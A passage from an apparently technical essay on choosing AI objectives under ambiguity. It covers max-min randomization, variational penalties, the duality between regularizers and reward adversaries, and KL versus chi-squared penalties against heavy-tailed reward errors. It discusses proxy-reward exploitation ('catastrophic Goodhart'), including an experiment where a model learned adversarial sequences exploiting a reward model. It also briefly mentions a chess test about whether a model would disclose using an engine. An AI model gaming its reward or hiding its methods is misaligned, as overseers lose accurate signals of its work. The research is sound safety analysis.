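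### When a random decision beats every fixed one

Delage and colleagues ask when randomizing helps someone who faces no opponent and has enough computing power to find the best fixed decision. Their decision maker ranks decisions by a measure of risk and has a randomizing device that is independent of everything uncertain in the problem.

Randomizing usually doesn't help when the probabilities are known. Someone who maximizes expected utility never gains from it, because the average of several options can't exceed the best of them. It also doesn't help if the risk measure and the set of feasible decisions are both convex. A set of decisions is convex if every blend of any two decisions' payoffs is also available, as when an investor can split money between two funds. A risk measure is convex if the risk of a blend is never greater than the average of the two separate risks.

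When the probabilities are ambiguous, the theorem goes the other way. It covers any decision maker who

- prefers higher payoffs, and counts a sure extra dollar as reducing risk by exactly one dollar;
- judges each decision by the worst distribution in the ambiguity set;
- changes the assessment only slightly when the distribution of payoffs changes slightly.

The theorem also assumes that the problem contains one quantity with a known uniform distribution and another that could have any bounded distribution. Under these conditions, there is some set of feasible decisions for which a random decision is strictly better than every fixed one. If the risk measure is convex, this set cannot be convex, because a weighted average of the decisions would then be feasible and do at least as well as randomizing among them.

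The proof uses an urn with balls of *K* colours in unknown proportions. The player names a colour and draws a ball, losing a dollar if the ball has that colour and winning a dollar otherwise. Whichever colour the player names, the worst case is an urn containing only that colour, which guarantees a loss. A player who names a colour at random loses with probability 1/*K* whatever the urn contains, so with enough colours the bet is nearly as good as a sure dollar.

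Delage and colleagues also give a less contrived example. A manager must pick one of five projects, knowing their chances of success only within limits. The best single project has a worst-case expected value of 0.50 million dollars. Choosing at random among three of the projects, with probabilities of 47, 30 and 23 per cent, raises the worst-case expected value to 1.48 million.

The third condition excludes anyone who cares only about the worst outcome that could actually occur. This exclusion matters for proxies. If all the hidden cost is on D, the 75/25 mixture yields 6 with probability 75% and 2 with probability 25%. A designer for whom 2 would be a disaster should choose C, which never yields less than 3.33, even though the mixture averages 5.

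The condition on the feasible set also has a practical use. Four rewrites of a program don't form a convex set, because no rewrite is three-quarters C and one-quarter D. But a company that runs the program on thousands of machines could install C on three-quarters of them and D on the rest. If the values of the machines' work add up, the average is at least 5 per machine without randomizing. Randomizing therefore helps only when the designers can't build such a blend.

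The theorem establishes that randomizing helps in some problem, but does not determine whether it helps in a given one. For the error sets used here, a simple test settles this. An option is max-min optimal without randomizing if, in some state that is worst for that option, no other option does better. If no option passes, a random draw will improve the guarantee. When the average error is limited to 0.4, C's value in its worst state is 3.33 while D's is 10, and D's value in its worst state is 2 while C's is 6. A and B also fail the test, so randomizing helps. When the limit is 0.1, D's value in its worst state is still 8, higher than that of any other option, so the agent should choose D outright.

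### The prior behind the mixture

A result by the statistician Abraham Wald makes the max-min rule look much less unusual. A *prior* is a probability distribution over the states, and a Bayes solution is a decision procedure that does best on average under some prior. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) showed that, under weak conditions, for any procedure that isn't a Bayes solution, some Bayes solution does at least as well in every state.

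Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that someone who chooses among randomized plans in Wald's way may have preferences that no single prior can explain, but always chooses as if they had a prior and maximized expected utility. This holds even if they follow the max-min rule.

In the example, the prior puts 62.5 per cent on the state where all the hidden cost is on D and 37.5 per cent on the state where it is all on C. The expected values are then

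$$D:\ 10-0.625\times 8=5,\qquad C:\ 6-0.375\times 2.67=5$$

with B at 2 and A at 0. An agent with this prior would be content with the 75/25 mixture. Averaging the costs over the prior gives 5 on D and 1 on C, which is the objective used earlier to prove that no policy can guarantee more than 5.

Followers of Savage can take this as support for their view that an agent should write down a prior and maximize expected value, since a max-min agent already acts as though it had a prior. One difficulty is that C, D and every mixture of them are worth 5 under the prior, so a Bayesian agent could just as well choose D for certain, which guarantees 2. The 75/25 proportion comes from the worst-case calculation, and the prior alone gives no reason to choose it.

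The prior also depends on the proxy scores, whereas a belief about the error need not. Suppose a recalculated proxy gives D a score of 12 instead of 10, while the designers' knowledge of hidden costs stays the same. The max-min rule still recommends the 75/25 mixture, now with a guarantee of 5.5. But to make C and D equal, the prior must now put 81.25 per cent on the state where D carries the whole cost. Under the old prior, D would be worth 7 and C only 5, so the agent would have no reason to mix. So although a max-min agent behaves like a single Bayesian within one decision problem planned as a whole, it would behave like two Bayesians with different priors if it faced the two proxies on separate occasions.

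Wald's theorem assumes that the agent can randomize and stick to the result. Without that ability, a max-min agent may be able to guarantee only 3.33. Its choice of C is still optimal under some prior, but in other problems a max-min choice may not be optimal under any prior, as Ellsberg's urns show.

### What people do with a coin

If ambiguity aversion is a preference for hedging, ambiguity-averse people should like Raiffa's coin. Dominiak and Schnedler (2009), in *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization*, tested this on 90 people at the University of Mannheim. One urn held ten white and ten yellow balls, and another held twenty in an unknown mix. Participants stated what various tickets were worth to them, including a "chameleon ticket" that became a bet on yellow from the unknown urn if a coin landed heads and a bet on white if it landed tails.

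Among the participants who valued white and yellow equally, 35 were ambiguity-averse. Only 6 of them valued the chameleon ticket above the plain bets, while 17 valued it the same and 12 valued it less. Those 12 would have paid to avoid the coin, which none of the leading theories predicts. In Saito's model, they have a negative δ. Dominiak and Schnedler suggest they may have disliked the complexity or the loss of control.

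Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, tested whether people hedge without being asked to. Participants could win 10 euros by betting on a bag that held one red and one blue chip, or 10.20 euros by betting on a bag whose two chips were of unknown colours. When they made just one choice, about 50 per cent took the known bag. Another group chose a bag twice, once for a bet on red and once for a bet on blue, knowing that a die would decide which choice counted. Someone who picks the unknown bag both times wins with probability one half whatever the bag holds, so the die provides the same hedge as Raiffa's coin. In this group, and in groups that made six choices, only 25 to 29 per cent consistently chose the known bag. About half of the ambiguity-averse participants apparently treated the die as a hedge.

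The timing of the die roll made no significant difference, whether it came before the choices or after the draw of the chips. In a follow-up with 215 participants, Baillon and colleagues filled the unknown bag only after the die had decided which bet counted. On Saito's and Ke and Zhang's accounts, this should make the hedge worthless. The share choosing the known bag was still 11 percentage points lower than among people who made a single choice. That difference is weak evidence (*p* = 0.093), partly because the pandemic cut the study short. If it is real, some people rely on a coin flip even when the error could still depend on the result.

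Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, explained the hedge to some participants, which neither of the other experiments did. Their known urn gave a 49 per cent chance of winning, and the unknown urn held 100 green and yellow balls. Some participants could also choose a coin bet, in which a third party tossed a coin after the draw from the urns and the experimenter bet on green or yellow accordingly. This bet had a 50 per cent chance of winning whichever colour had been drawn, so choosing the known urn over it was a mistake under any standard theory. Each person made one choice, in some groups after watching two short videos. One explained Raiffa's argument, and the other explained that once the coin has landed, the chance of winning is unknown again.

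| | Known urn, no coin bet offered | Known urn, coin bet offered | Coin bet, when offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No video | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| Both videos | 58% | 23% | 55% |

The videos contained no new facts about the bets, so the increase in coin bets they produced suggests that many people hadn't understood the problem from the standard instructions. When the coin bet wasn't on offer, the share choosing the known urn went up instead, though that change could easily be chance with about 60 people in each group. Even after both videos, 23 per cent chose the known urn when a better bet was available.

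Kuzmics and colleagues count a choice as normatively appealing if a person still makes it after thorough reflection. By that standard, the experiment gives ambiguity aversion some support, but it can't settle how an artificial agent should choose. Whether the 75/25 mixture averages at least 5 in every state depends on the arithmetic and on whether the hidden losses change with the draw, not on whether people like coin flips. Designers can use the experiments to anticipate how the people around the system may react. Some users and reviewers will dislike a random choice even when it improves the guarantee, and others will trust one where the hedge doesn't work.

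### Obeying the draw

Suppose the agent has drawn D and applies the max-min rule again. D guarantees 2, C guarantees 3.33 and a new draw guarantees 5, so the agent would prefer to draw again. It would prefer this even if it had drawn C. Kuzmics and colleagues observe that an ambiguity-averse person in this position could keep tossing the coin forever.

An agent gets the full benefit of randomizing only if it acts on the draw. An agent that draws D a quarter of the time and follows through has a guarantee of 5. If it instead switches to C whenever it draws D, it always chooses C, so its guarantee is 3.33 even before it draws. If it allows itself a single second draw after D, it ends up with D only one time in sixteen, and its guarantee is 3.75.

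Delage and colleagues discuss this inconsistency and suggest commitment devices that people already use. The decision maker can have a third party carry out the decision, sign a contract with a penalty for deviating, or announce the plan publicly. They also accept that some people will see the problem as a reason to reject any criterion that rewards randomizing. An agent that used the 62.5/37.5 prior after the draw would have no motive to disobey the draw or to obey it, since C and D are equal under that prior.

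For software, the third party can be a separate program that makes the draw once, records it and carries out the selected plan, so the agent's view of D after the draw makes no difference. The designers have to fix the list of finished plans and their probabilities beforehand, and choose a source of randomness that the agent can't influence and that is independent of the proxy's error. They also have to decide how many draws to make. If a thousand copies of the agent share one draw, they all take D a quarter of the time. If each copy gets a separate draw, about 250 take D, and the total value will be close to its average. The expected value is the same either way, but separate draws make a very bad total much less likely.

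A human reviewer can also undo the benefit of randomizing. Suppose a reviewer rejects D whenever it is drawn and substitutes A, the engineers' usual choice. The system then takes C 75 per cent of the time and A 25 per cent, which guarantees only 2.5, less than the 3.33 that C alone guarantees. A reviewer who would never accept D should remove it from the list before the draw, so that the designers can recalculate the best policy. Without D, that policy is to choose C every time.

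## Penalizing implausible errors instead of excluding them

The max-min rule gives full weight to every objective in the error set and none to any outside it. In the four-option example, a hidden loss of 8 on D counts fully and a loss of 8.1 doesn't count at all, but hardly any designer knows a proxy's error that precisely. A softer rule considers every error but adds a penalty to the policy's value under implausible ones. An implausible error then affects the choice only if the damage it would do exceeds its penalty.

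### Variational preferences

The economists Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini gave this rule its axioms in 2006 and called it *variational preferences*. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, set out the definition for readers in machine learning. The chooser values an act *f* at

$$J(f)=\min_{P}\Big\{\int u(f)\,dP+\rho(P)\Big\}$$

where *P* ranges over all probability distributions over the states. The penalty ρ(*P*) is never negative, and it is zero for the distribution that the chooser trusts most. If ρ is zero inside some set of distributions and infinite outside it, the formula becomes the max-min rule.

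The two rules differ in one axiom. Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence requires that the ranking of two acts stay the same when both are mixed with the same certain outcome, in any proportion. Variational preferences require only that the ranking of the two mixtures stay the same when a different certain outcome is used in the same proportion. A variational chooser can therefore be cautious when the stakes are large and nearly neutral toward ambiguity when they are small.

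Hansen and Sargent proposed the best-known case, *multiplier preferences*. The chooser starts from a best guess *P*₀, and the penalty is ξ times the relative entropy of *P* from *P*₀:

$$\rho(P)=\xi\sum_j P_j\log\frac{P_j}{P_{0,j}}$$

Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. ξ sets how fast the chooser's trust in a distribution falls with its distance from *P*₀. The chooser maximizes the average under *P*₀ when ξ is very large and reasons from the worst case when ξ is close to zero.

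Suppose the designers' best guess is a 90 per cent chance that the proxy is exact and a 10 per cent chance that it overstates D's value by 8. On average D is worth 9.2 and C is worth 6, so an agent that trusts the guess takes D. An agent using the multiplier rule with ξ = 1 chooses D 27 per cent of the time and C otherwise. For that mixture, the penalized worst case raises the chance that the proxy is wrong from 10 to 50 per cent, which makes C and D equally good. With ξ = 2 the agent chooses D 55 per cent of the time, and with ξ above about 3.6 it always does.

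The designers must choose both *P*₀ and the penalty, with little guidance from the theory. As Hansen and Sargent note, the 2006 axioms leave the form of the penalty open, much as the axioms for choice under risk leave the utility function open. But the designers get a guarantee that weakens only gradually as their best guess, *P*₀, becomes less accurate. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026) state this guarantee for losses in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*. For an agent, it means that the average value under any *P* is at least *J* − ρ(*P*).

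### From a penalty on errors to a penalty on the policy

Machine-learning engineers also use penalties, but they usually apply them to the agent's policy, as ORPO does by charging for departures from γ. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that such a charge amounts to insurance against errors in the reward. Their tool is convex duality, which here pairs each penalty Φ on the policy with a penalty Ψ on the hidden costs:

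$$\max_{\pi}\Big\{\sum_i\pi_i s_i-\Phi(\pi)\Big\}=\max_{\pi}\min_{c}\Big\{\sum_i\pi_i(s_i-c_i)+\Psi(c)\Big\}$$

The right-hand side describes a game. The agent picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent picks the hidden costs that hurt the agent most after taking their penalty into account.

Take half the average squared cost under γ as the penalty on errors:

$$\Psi(c)=\tfrac12\sum_i\gamma_i c_i^2$$

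For a given policy, raising *cᵢ* slightly lowers the agent's value by π*ᵢ* per unit and raises the penalty by γ*ᵢcᵢ* per unit. The worst cost is where these balance, at *cᵢ* = π*ᵢ*/γ*ᵢ*. Substituting it back gives the penalty on the policy:

$$\Phi(\pi)=\tfrac12\sum_i\frac{\pi_i^2}{\gamma_i}$$

Apart from a constant, this is half the chi-squared divergence that ORPO uses. The best policy is then

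$$\pi_i=\gamma_i\,\max(s_i-\lambda,\,0)$$

with λ set so that the probabilities add up to one. In the example λ = 2, which gives C a probability of 0.15 × 4 = 60 per cent and D a probability of 0.05 × 8 = 40 per cent. B scores exactly 2 and drops out, as does A. The worst errors are 4 on C and 8 on D, so both options are then worth 2. Brekelmans and colleagues call this the indifference condition: against the worst reward changes, the agent has no reason to prefer one of its chosen options to another.

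The result depends on the strength of the error penalty. Multiplying the penalty by 5 or more makes large errors so implausible that the agent chooses D with certainty. Halving it instead makes the agent choose B with some probability again, and weakening it further does the same for A.

The economists' penalty and the engineers' are easy to confuse because relative entropy often appears in both. Hansen and Sargent compare two distributions over states, which describe beliefs about the error. The engineers compare the agent's policy with γ, and these are distributions over options. Because the trusted distribution γ records how engineers behave and not where they believe the proxy is wrong, an engineer who penalizes departures from it has not adopted multiplier preferences. The policy penalty with squared costs does belong to the wider variational family, with ρ(*P*) equal to the average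 of Ψ(*c*) under *P*. It attaches a fixed penalty to each possible error and needs no probabilities for them.

Squared costs also correspond to a limit that designers could estimate from samples of ordinary behaviour, as they would *k*. The 60/40 mixture is the max-min choice if they know only that the root-mean-square hidden cost under γ is at most about 2.37. They couldn't choose the penalty strength from the limit of 0.4 on the average cost, because the two limits describe different properties of the proxy.

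### How the penalty shapes the choice

Relative entropy produces a different policy. With a strength of 2, the agent maximizes

$$\sum_i\pi_i s_i-2\sum_i\pi_i\log\frac{\pi_i}{\gamma_i}$$

and the solution multiplies each option's usual probability by an exponential of its score:

$$\pi_i\propto\gamma_i\,e^{s_i/2}$$

The agent chooses D about 63 per cent of the time, C 26 per cent, B 7 per cent and A 4 per cent. Every option gets some probability, however poor its score.

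The reason lies in the errors that this penalty insures against. The worst case lowers D by 5.07 and C by 1.07, but it raises B by 2.93 and A by 4.93, until all four are worth 4.93. The less often the agent chooses an option, the more the imaginary opponent can raise its value, without limit, so dropping A altogether never pays. Brekelmans and colleagues express the opponent's limit as a constraint, which for this strength is

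$$\sum_i\gamma_i\,e^{c_i/2}\le 1$$

If every cost is zero, the left side is already 1, so the opponent can lower one option's value only by raising another's. That conflicts with the example's assumption that the proxy never understates. If the designers keep that assumption and use the matching penalty on errors,

$$\Psi(c)=2\sum_i\gamma_i\,(e^{c_i/2}-1)$$

the agent drops A and B after all and chooses C 29 per cent and D 71 per cent of the time. An engineer who adds a standard relative-entropy penalty therefore insures against undervalued options too, perhaps without meaning to.

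The table below shows what each policy earns under four possible errors. The error in the last column exceeds the limit of 0.4, because a hidden loss of 16 on D averages 0.8 under γ.

| Policy | No error | 0.4 on every option | 8 on D | 16 on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min under the 0.4 limit: C 75%, D 25% | 7.0 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Quadratic penalty: C 60%, D 40% | 7.6 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Relative entropy: A 4%, B 7%, C 26%, D 63% | 8.0 | 7.6 | 2.9 | −2.1 |
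| D for certain | 10.0 | 9.6 | 2.0 | −6.0 |

The 60/40 mixture scores 0.6 higher than the quantilizer if there is no error or the error is spread evenly, and 0.6 lower if D carries all the error that the limit allows. If these are the only three possibilities, designers who think the concentrated error is less likely than the other two combined should prefer 60/40. The relative-entropy policy is closer to plain maximization, but it still chooses one of the two weakest options 11 per cent of the time.

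Brekelmans and colleagues place both penalties in the family of α-divergences, with relative entropy at α = 1 and the quadratic penalty at α = 2. Every penalty in this family with α above 1 can give low-scoring options zero probability.

They illustrate the duality in a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 for picking up a pill, loses 1 for stepping into water, and discounts rewards by 1 per cent per step. They train it with relative-entropy penalties of several strengths, using uniformly random movement as the reference, and compute the worst reward changes for each policy. Just to the left of the goal, these changes reduce the reward for moving right and raise the reward for moving up or down towards the water. Under a strong penalty the agent withstands large changes but has a lower penalized value, while under a weak one it rarely leaves a single path and withstands only small changes.

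The changes leave each trained agent indifferent among its actions, as the theory requires, so the experiment confirms the calculation. But it doesn't show that the covered changes resemble the mistakes designers make. A designer who forgot to penalize the water, for example, would have made one large error in a few squares, with no balancing error elsewhere.

### Doubting every objective on the list

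Designers sometimes have several candidate objectives in mind. They may be unsure which one is right, and they may also suspect that none is. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, separate these doubts. Their decision maker, such as an official choosing a climate policy, has a set *M* of *structured* models, each with a scientific rationale. All other probability distributions are *unstructured*, and they matter only as ways in which the structured models might be wrong. The decision maker values an act at

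$$\min_{P}\Big\{\int u(f)\,dP+\min_{m\in M}d(P,m)\Big\}$$

where *d*(*P*, *m*) measures how far the distribution *P* lies from the model *m*. The penalty is zero for the structured models and grows with the distance from the nearest one.

If the penalty is infinite for every unstructured model, the formula reduces to max-min over *M*. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe a max-min chooser as neutral towards misspecification because it guards against the worst model in *M* but ignores the possibility that every model in *M* is wrong.

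For a reward function, the structured models are candidate objectives. In the chess test, these could be winning with any tools and winning unaided. Uncertainty about which of the two is intended is ambiguity, and one clarifying sentence could resolve it. But the evaluators may have mainly wanted to learn whether the model would disclose its use of the engine. Neither objective covers that, and a designer who compares only those two has no reason to discover the omission.

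Suppose the list in the four-option example has two objectives. In one, the proxy is exact, and in the other, D has a hidden cost of 8. For designers who doubt the list, the quadratic penalty applies to the difference between the actual and listed costs.

| Doubt between the two objectives | Trusts the list | Doubts the list |
|---|---|---|
| Averages them with equal weight | C or D, both worth 6 | B 12%, C 66%, D 22% |
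| Assumes the worse one | C 100% | B 24%, C 72%, D 4% |

Someone who trusts the list and assumes the worse objective always chooses C, because C is worth 6 under both objectives. Someone who doubts the list spreads the probability across more than one option, because an unlisted flaw might affect C. Some of that probability goes to B, which engineers choose twice as often as C.

Earlier criteria fixed how one doubt was treated to study the other. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' main formula takes the worst case over the structured models. A criterion that Giacomo Lanzani axiomatized in 2025 instead averages over the models, with a multiplier penalty around each, much as in the top right cell of the table. Maselli's *Misspecification Averse Preferences* (2025) generalizes both. Its decision maker first values an act under each model as if that model were the best approximation available, allowing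 for error around it, and then combines those values. Because each step has its own parameter, two people can be equally wary of choosing the wrong model while one trusts the whole list of models much less.

Maselli applies this to a monopolist who posts a price without knowing how much buyers will pay. Ball and Kattwinkel had found that a max-min seller's guaranteed profit can collapse to zero if there is an arbitrarily small error in the posited set of demand distributions. For example, a seller who charges exactly what she thinks buyers will pay sells nothing if they will pay slightly less. Maselli shows that this sudden collapse disappears if the seller has any concern about misspecification. Some max-min guarantees are less fragile. If the limit in the four-option example is 0.41 instead of 0.4, the quantilizer's guarantee falls only from 5 to 4.95.

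Designers may also trust some facts about the proxy more than others. Andrews and colleagues study researchers who trust a statistical model's predictions about certain averages but doubt the rest of the model. Their *constrained multiplier* rule treats the trusted averages as fixed limits and penalizes all other departures from the model by relative entropy. Applying the same idea to the example with the quadratic penalty means also keeping the limit of 0.4. The agent still chooses 60 per cent C and 40 per cent D, but the penalized worst-case value rises from 4.8 to 5.7 because the limit excludes the worst errors.

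Two results from Andrews and colleagues count against adding caution by habit. With squared-error loss and no limits on how the model may fail, the standard maximum-likelihood estimator stays optimal in large samples, so a general worry about misspecification is no reason to change the estimate. Researchers who estimate only from the averages they trust, and discard the rest of the model, lose accuracy unless they are extremely averse to misspecification. Researchers must still choose how averse to be, but Andrews and colleagues find that in simple one-parameter problems, two simple rules adapt to an unknown degree of concern almost as well as much more flexible ones. These results are about estimation and may not carry over to an agent that searches for high scores.

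### Errors with heavy tails

Developers of language models routinely use relative-entropy penalties. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model is trained to maximize a score from a *reward model*, which approximates people's judgments, minus a penalty for drifting from the language model's behaviour before this training. That earlier behaviour corresponds to γ.

If we add to the example a fifth option, E, that scores 40 and that engineers choose once in a million times, the relative-entropy rule chooses E 98 per cent of the time. The quadratic rule chooses it 0.004 per cent of the time, and the quantilizer 0.0005 per cent.

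Relative entropy fails here because its penalty for favouring an option grows only with the logarithm of the option's rarity. Choosing E for certain incurs a penalty of 2 × log(1,000,000), about 27.6 points, which leaves 12.4, still more than the penalized value of 4.93 for the other four options together. The matching penalties on errors show the same problem. If E's entire score is false, it overstates E's value by 40 points. The exponential penalty Ψ that goes with relative entropy adds 970 points for that error, compared with 0.0008 for the quadratic penalty, so under relative entropy the error has almost no effect on the choice.

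Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for *heavy-tailed* scores, whose extreme values are more common than any exponential decay would allow. If the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target, however high, and any limit on relative entropy, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit by making extreme scores slightly more likely.

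Suppose the score exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³ for every *t* above 1, so its average is 1.5. An agent that scores above a million once in 100,000 tries, instead of once in 10¹⁸, raises the average to about 16.5. This change has a relative entropy of only about 0.0003 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million, so a quadratic penalty would rule it out.

When the heavy tail comes from error and the true value is light-tailed, the proxy reward along such a sequence of policies can grow without limit while the true value ends up no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. They prove that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. They think an ordinary penalty will more often lead to a policy with both high reward and high relative entropy, which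 might still be useful. They worry more about a fixed cap on relative entropy, because the agent can then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though one test on random sequences was ambiguous. They then searched directly for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1 per cent of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is very little for a relative entropy of 13.35. That is reassuring about those reward models, but they had only 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and a light tail for the whole score is only indirect evidence about its errors. Designers could also cap the reward, which removes the tail. A cap would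 be a mistake for an agent that trades shares, because the agent would then ignore the size of very large gains and losses.

Several teams have proposed chi-squared penalties for language models. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) introduced χPO, which adds one to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO already includes a relative-entropy penalty, so χPO uses both. In the example, combining the two penalties with strength 1 gives A 6 per cent, B 18, C 45 and D 31. If E is available, the agent chooses it about 0.003 per cent of the time, because relative entropy keeps every option possible while the chi-squared penalty limits the probability of rare options.

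*SquareχPO* (2025) attributes χPO's advantage over DPO to the training data each needs to guarantee a good result. χPO needs data that cover the behaviour of one good policy, whereas DPO needs data that cover every policy it might consider. This matters for proxy rewards because nobody has data on the strange behaviour that a flawed reward model might favour.

Other methods leave the model unchanged and reweight its answers when it is used. The usual approach, best-of-*N*, draws *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so increasing *N* also optimizes the score more strongly. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes a sampler that approximates the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. In the example, with the penalty parameter set to 1, that policy chooses C exactly 60 per cent of the time and D 40 per cent. Drawing more samples improves the approximation to this policy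 without loosening the penalty. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes such linear reweighting as more pessimistic than exponential reweighting.

Developers still have to choose how strong the penalty should be. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) offers another regularizer, whose performance never falls as *N* grows. It also needs tuning and otherwise performs much like best-of-*N*, so according to the paper, developers will probably keep using the simpler method where they don't need that property.

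Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They use Rényi divergence, a family of measures in which order 1 is relative entropy and order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model, and judged the results with a stronger 1.7-billion-parameter reward model. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of answers. They trained for up to 1,500 steps and evaluated the model on 128 new prompts every 10 steps.

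With relative entropy and heavy-tailed scores, the stronger model's rating rose and then collapsed while the proxy score kept climbing. With orders 2 to 10, the rating typically rose and levelled off. In a second experiment, without artificial tails, an attacking model with 1.7 billion parameters learned from 5,000 prompts to produce token sequences that exploited flaws in an 8-billion-parameter reward model. An independent reward model's rating of the attacking model's output again rose and fell under relative entropy, and levelled off under orders 2 and 4.

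These experiments favour chi-squared penalties, but they don't isolate the effect of the penalty's form. Zhang and colleagues used the same penalty weight for every order of Rényi divergence, which never decreases as the order rises. Higher orders therefore penalized any given departure from the starting model at least as heavily as lower ones, and part of the benefit may come from staying closer to that model. A relative-entropy run with a larger weight would be a useful comparison. The stronger reward models are also proxies for human judgment.

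Zhang and colleagues' main theorem limits how far the *proxy* reward can rise for a given divergence. This prevents runaway scores but doesn't guarantee any improvement in true value. The theorem also assumes tails that fall faster than any power of the score, and chi-squared penalties can fail when tails are heavier. If the score exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*^1.5, its average is finite but its variance is infinite, and an agent can again raise its average score without limit while incurring almost no chi-squared penalty. A penalty based on a divergence of order 4 would stop this agent, but would fail if the tail were heavy enough. At infinite order, the divergence depends only on the largest ratio π*ᵢ*/γ*ᵢ*. A quantilizer caps that ratio, which works whenever the average error under γ is finite.

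## Putting probabilities on the possible errors

Most of the penalties in the previous section let designers discount implausible errors without saying how likely each error is. But a team that has audited hundreds of similar proxies may know how often they overstate an option's value and by how much. An agent that trusts these figures faces risk but no ambiguity, so it can calculate each option's average true value and pick the option with the highest. It has no reason to randomize, but the option it picks may not have the highest proxy score.

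### An agent that trusts its figures

Suppose one option in the four-option example carries the whole hidden cost, and each is equally likely to be the one. D loses 8 one time in four, so it is worth 8 on average, compared with 5.33 for C, 1.67 for B and −0.2 for A, and the agent takes D. It would switch to C only if it thought D had a more than 55 per cent chance of carrying the cost, with the remaining probability split equally among the other three.

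In a search through thousands of options, the agent may know nothing about an option except its proxy score. It then needs the average true value of the options at each score. If that average keeps rising with the score, the agent should maximize the proxy. If the average peaks and then falls, the agent should truncate the search at the peak, ignoring all options with higher scores, and deterministically take an option at the peak.

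El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out which of these happens when the proxy is the true value plus an independent error. The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions:

| True value | Error | What happens among the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | True value levels off |
| Normal | Normal | True value keeps rising, though its correlation with the proxy slowly fades |
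| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | True value rises, then falls back to the average of all options |
| Power law | Power law, thinner tail | The proxy becomes an almost perfect guide |
| Power law | Power law, thicker tail | Higher scores go with lower true values |

The third row is the most worrying, and a small example shows how it arises. Suppose true values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the error exceeds *x* with probability (0.1/*x*)³ for every *x* above 0.1. Options that score 1.1 have an average true value of 0.95. At a score of 2 the average is 0.71, and at 5 it is 0.57. To score 1.1, a worthless option needs an error of 1.1 and a perfect one needs an error of 0.1, which is more than 14,000 times as likely. To score 5, the worthless option needs an error of 5 and the perfect one needs an error of 4, but here the larger error is still 40 per cent as likely as the smaller.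 A very high score is therefore weak evidence of the option's value. With an exponential error, this ratio stays the same as the score rises, which is why true value levels off in the first row instead of falling.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for power-law errors and a bounded true value. If the proxy and the true value have correlation ρ, selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options can be counterproductive. An agent should therefore select at least about the top half with a correlation of 0.9, and at least the top 14 per cent with 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is much too strict in other cases. In one calculation where true value also had a power-law tail, the rule gave a limit of one option in 256, but selection became harmful only at about one in four million.

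They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose stated tastes drift toward whatever the user has already seen. The proxy underestimated this drift. Among 100,000 settings of the system, the best had a true score of 56,539. The setting with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, although proxy and true scores had a correlation of 0.8.

Every row of the table assumes that the error is independent of the true value. Results can be worse without that assumption. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has a thicker tail for worse options. As the agent pushes the proxy up, the average true value falls without limit.

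Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence more closely. If true value and error are jointly normal, with variances *v* and *w* and covariance *h*, then at very high scores each further unit of proxy brings

$$\frac{v+h}{v+w+2h}$$

units of true value. This is always positive if true value varies more than the error does. It can be negative otherwise, but only if the proxy and the true value have a negative correlation over the whole population, which an ordinary audit would probably reveal.

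In their second case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the true value is small. True value then falls to its minimum as the proxy rises, and it falls faster when the error has a *lighter* tail. If the error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*², options that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001, compared with 1 for all options. If the probability is 1/*x*³, the average is about 0.000001. So designers who have checked only how heavy the tail is can still be badly wrong about the effect of optimizing.

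An agent that knew all this would stop in the right place. But the stopping point depends on the errors at scores that ordinary options almost never reach, and auditing ordinary options provides very little evidence about those errors. More often, the designers will have a few candidate objectives and rough probabilities for them.

### The smooth ambiguity model

An agent that maximizes expected value treats a rough guess of 25 per cent exactly like the 25 per cent of a fair four-sided die. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that keeps the guess but treats it with more caution. Applied to hidden costs, it chooses the policy that maximizes

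$$\sum_j\mu_j\,\varphi\big(V(\pi,c^{(j)})\big)$$

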